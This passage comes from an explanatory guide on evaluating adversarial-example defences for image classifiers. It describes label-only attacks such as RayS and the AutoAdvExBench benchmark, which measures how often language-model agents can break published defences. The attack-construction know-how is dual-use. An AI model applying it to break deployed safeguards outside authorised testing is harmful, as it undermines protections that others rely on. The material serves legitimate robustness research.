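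For the fifth step, Square is a good default, but it relies on the model's scores, which a defence can distort. Croce and colleagues examined a defence that changes each image to make the classifier more confident in its current answer. The defence's reported robust accuracy was 79.2%. They used RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, and measured 66.6% both with and without the defence.

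### Can AI agents build these attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do the work. The benchmark gives an AI agent the description and code of an image defence and asks it to produce adversarial images. A program then scores the agent by measuring the defence's accuracy on those images.

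A search for defences across about 612,000 papers found 211 suitable ones with public code. Most of the code still did not run after a few hours of work. The final set contains 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified defences from a self-study course.

An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defences but only 13% of the research ones. The best agent on the research defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the course defences. The course defences are also based on published ones, but were rewritten to be easy to analyse, so much of the difficulty of the research defences probably came from working with untidy code. Giving the agents a published attack on the defence did not significantly improve their success.

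Those results date from March 2025 and are no guide to what agents can do now, because AI models have improved so much since then. Searching over solver states, gradient estimates and step sizes suits an agent, since it involves many similar experiments with an automatic score. The evaluator should still check the saved images with a separate program, as Zhang and colleagues did for the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence.
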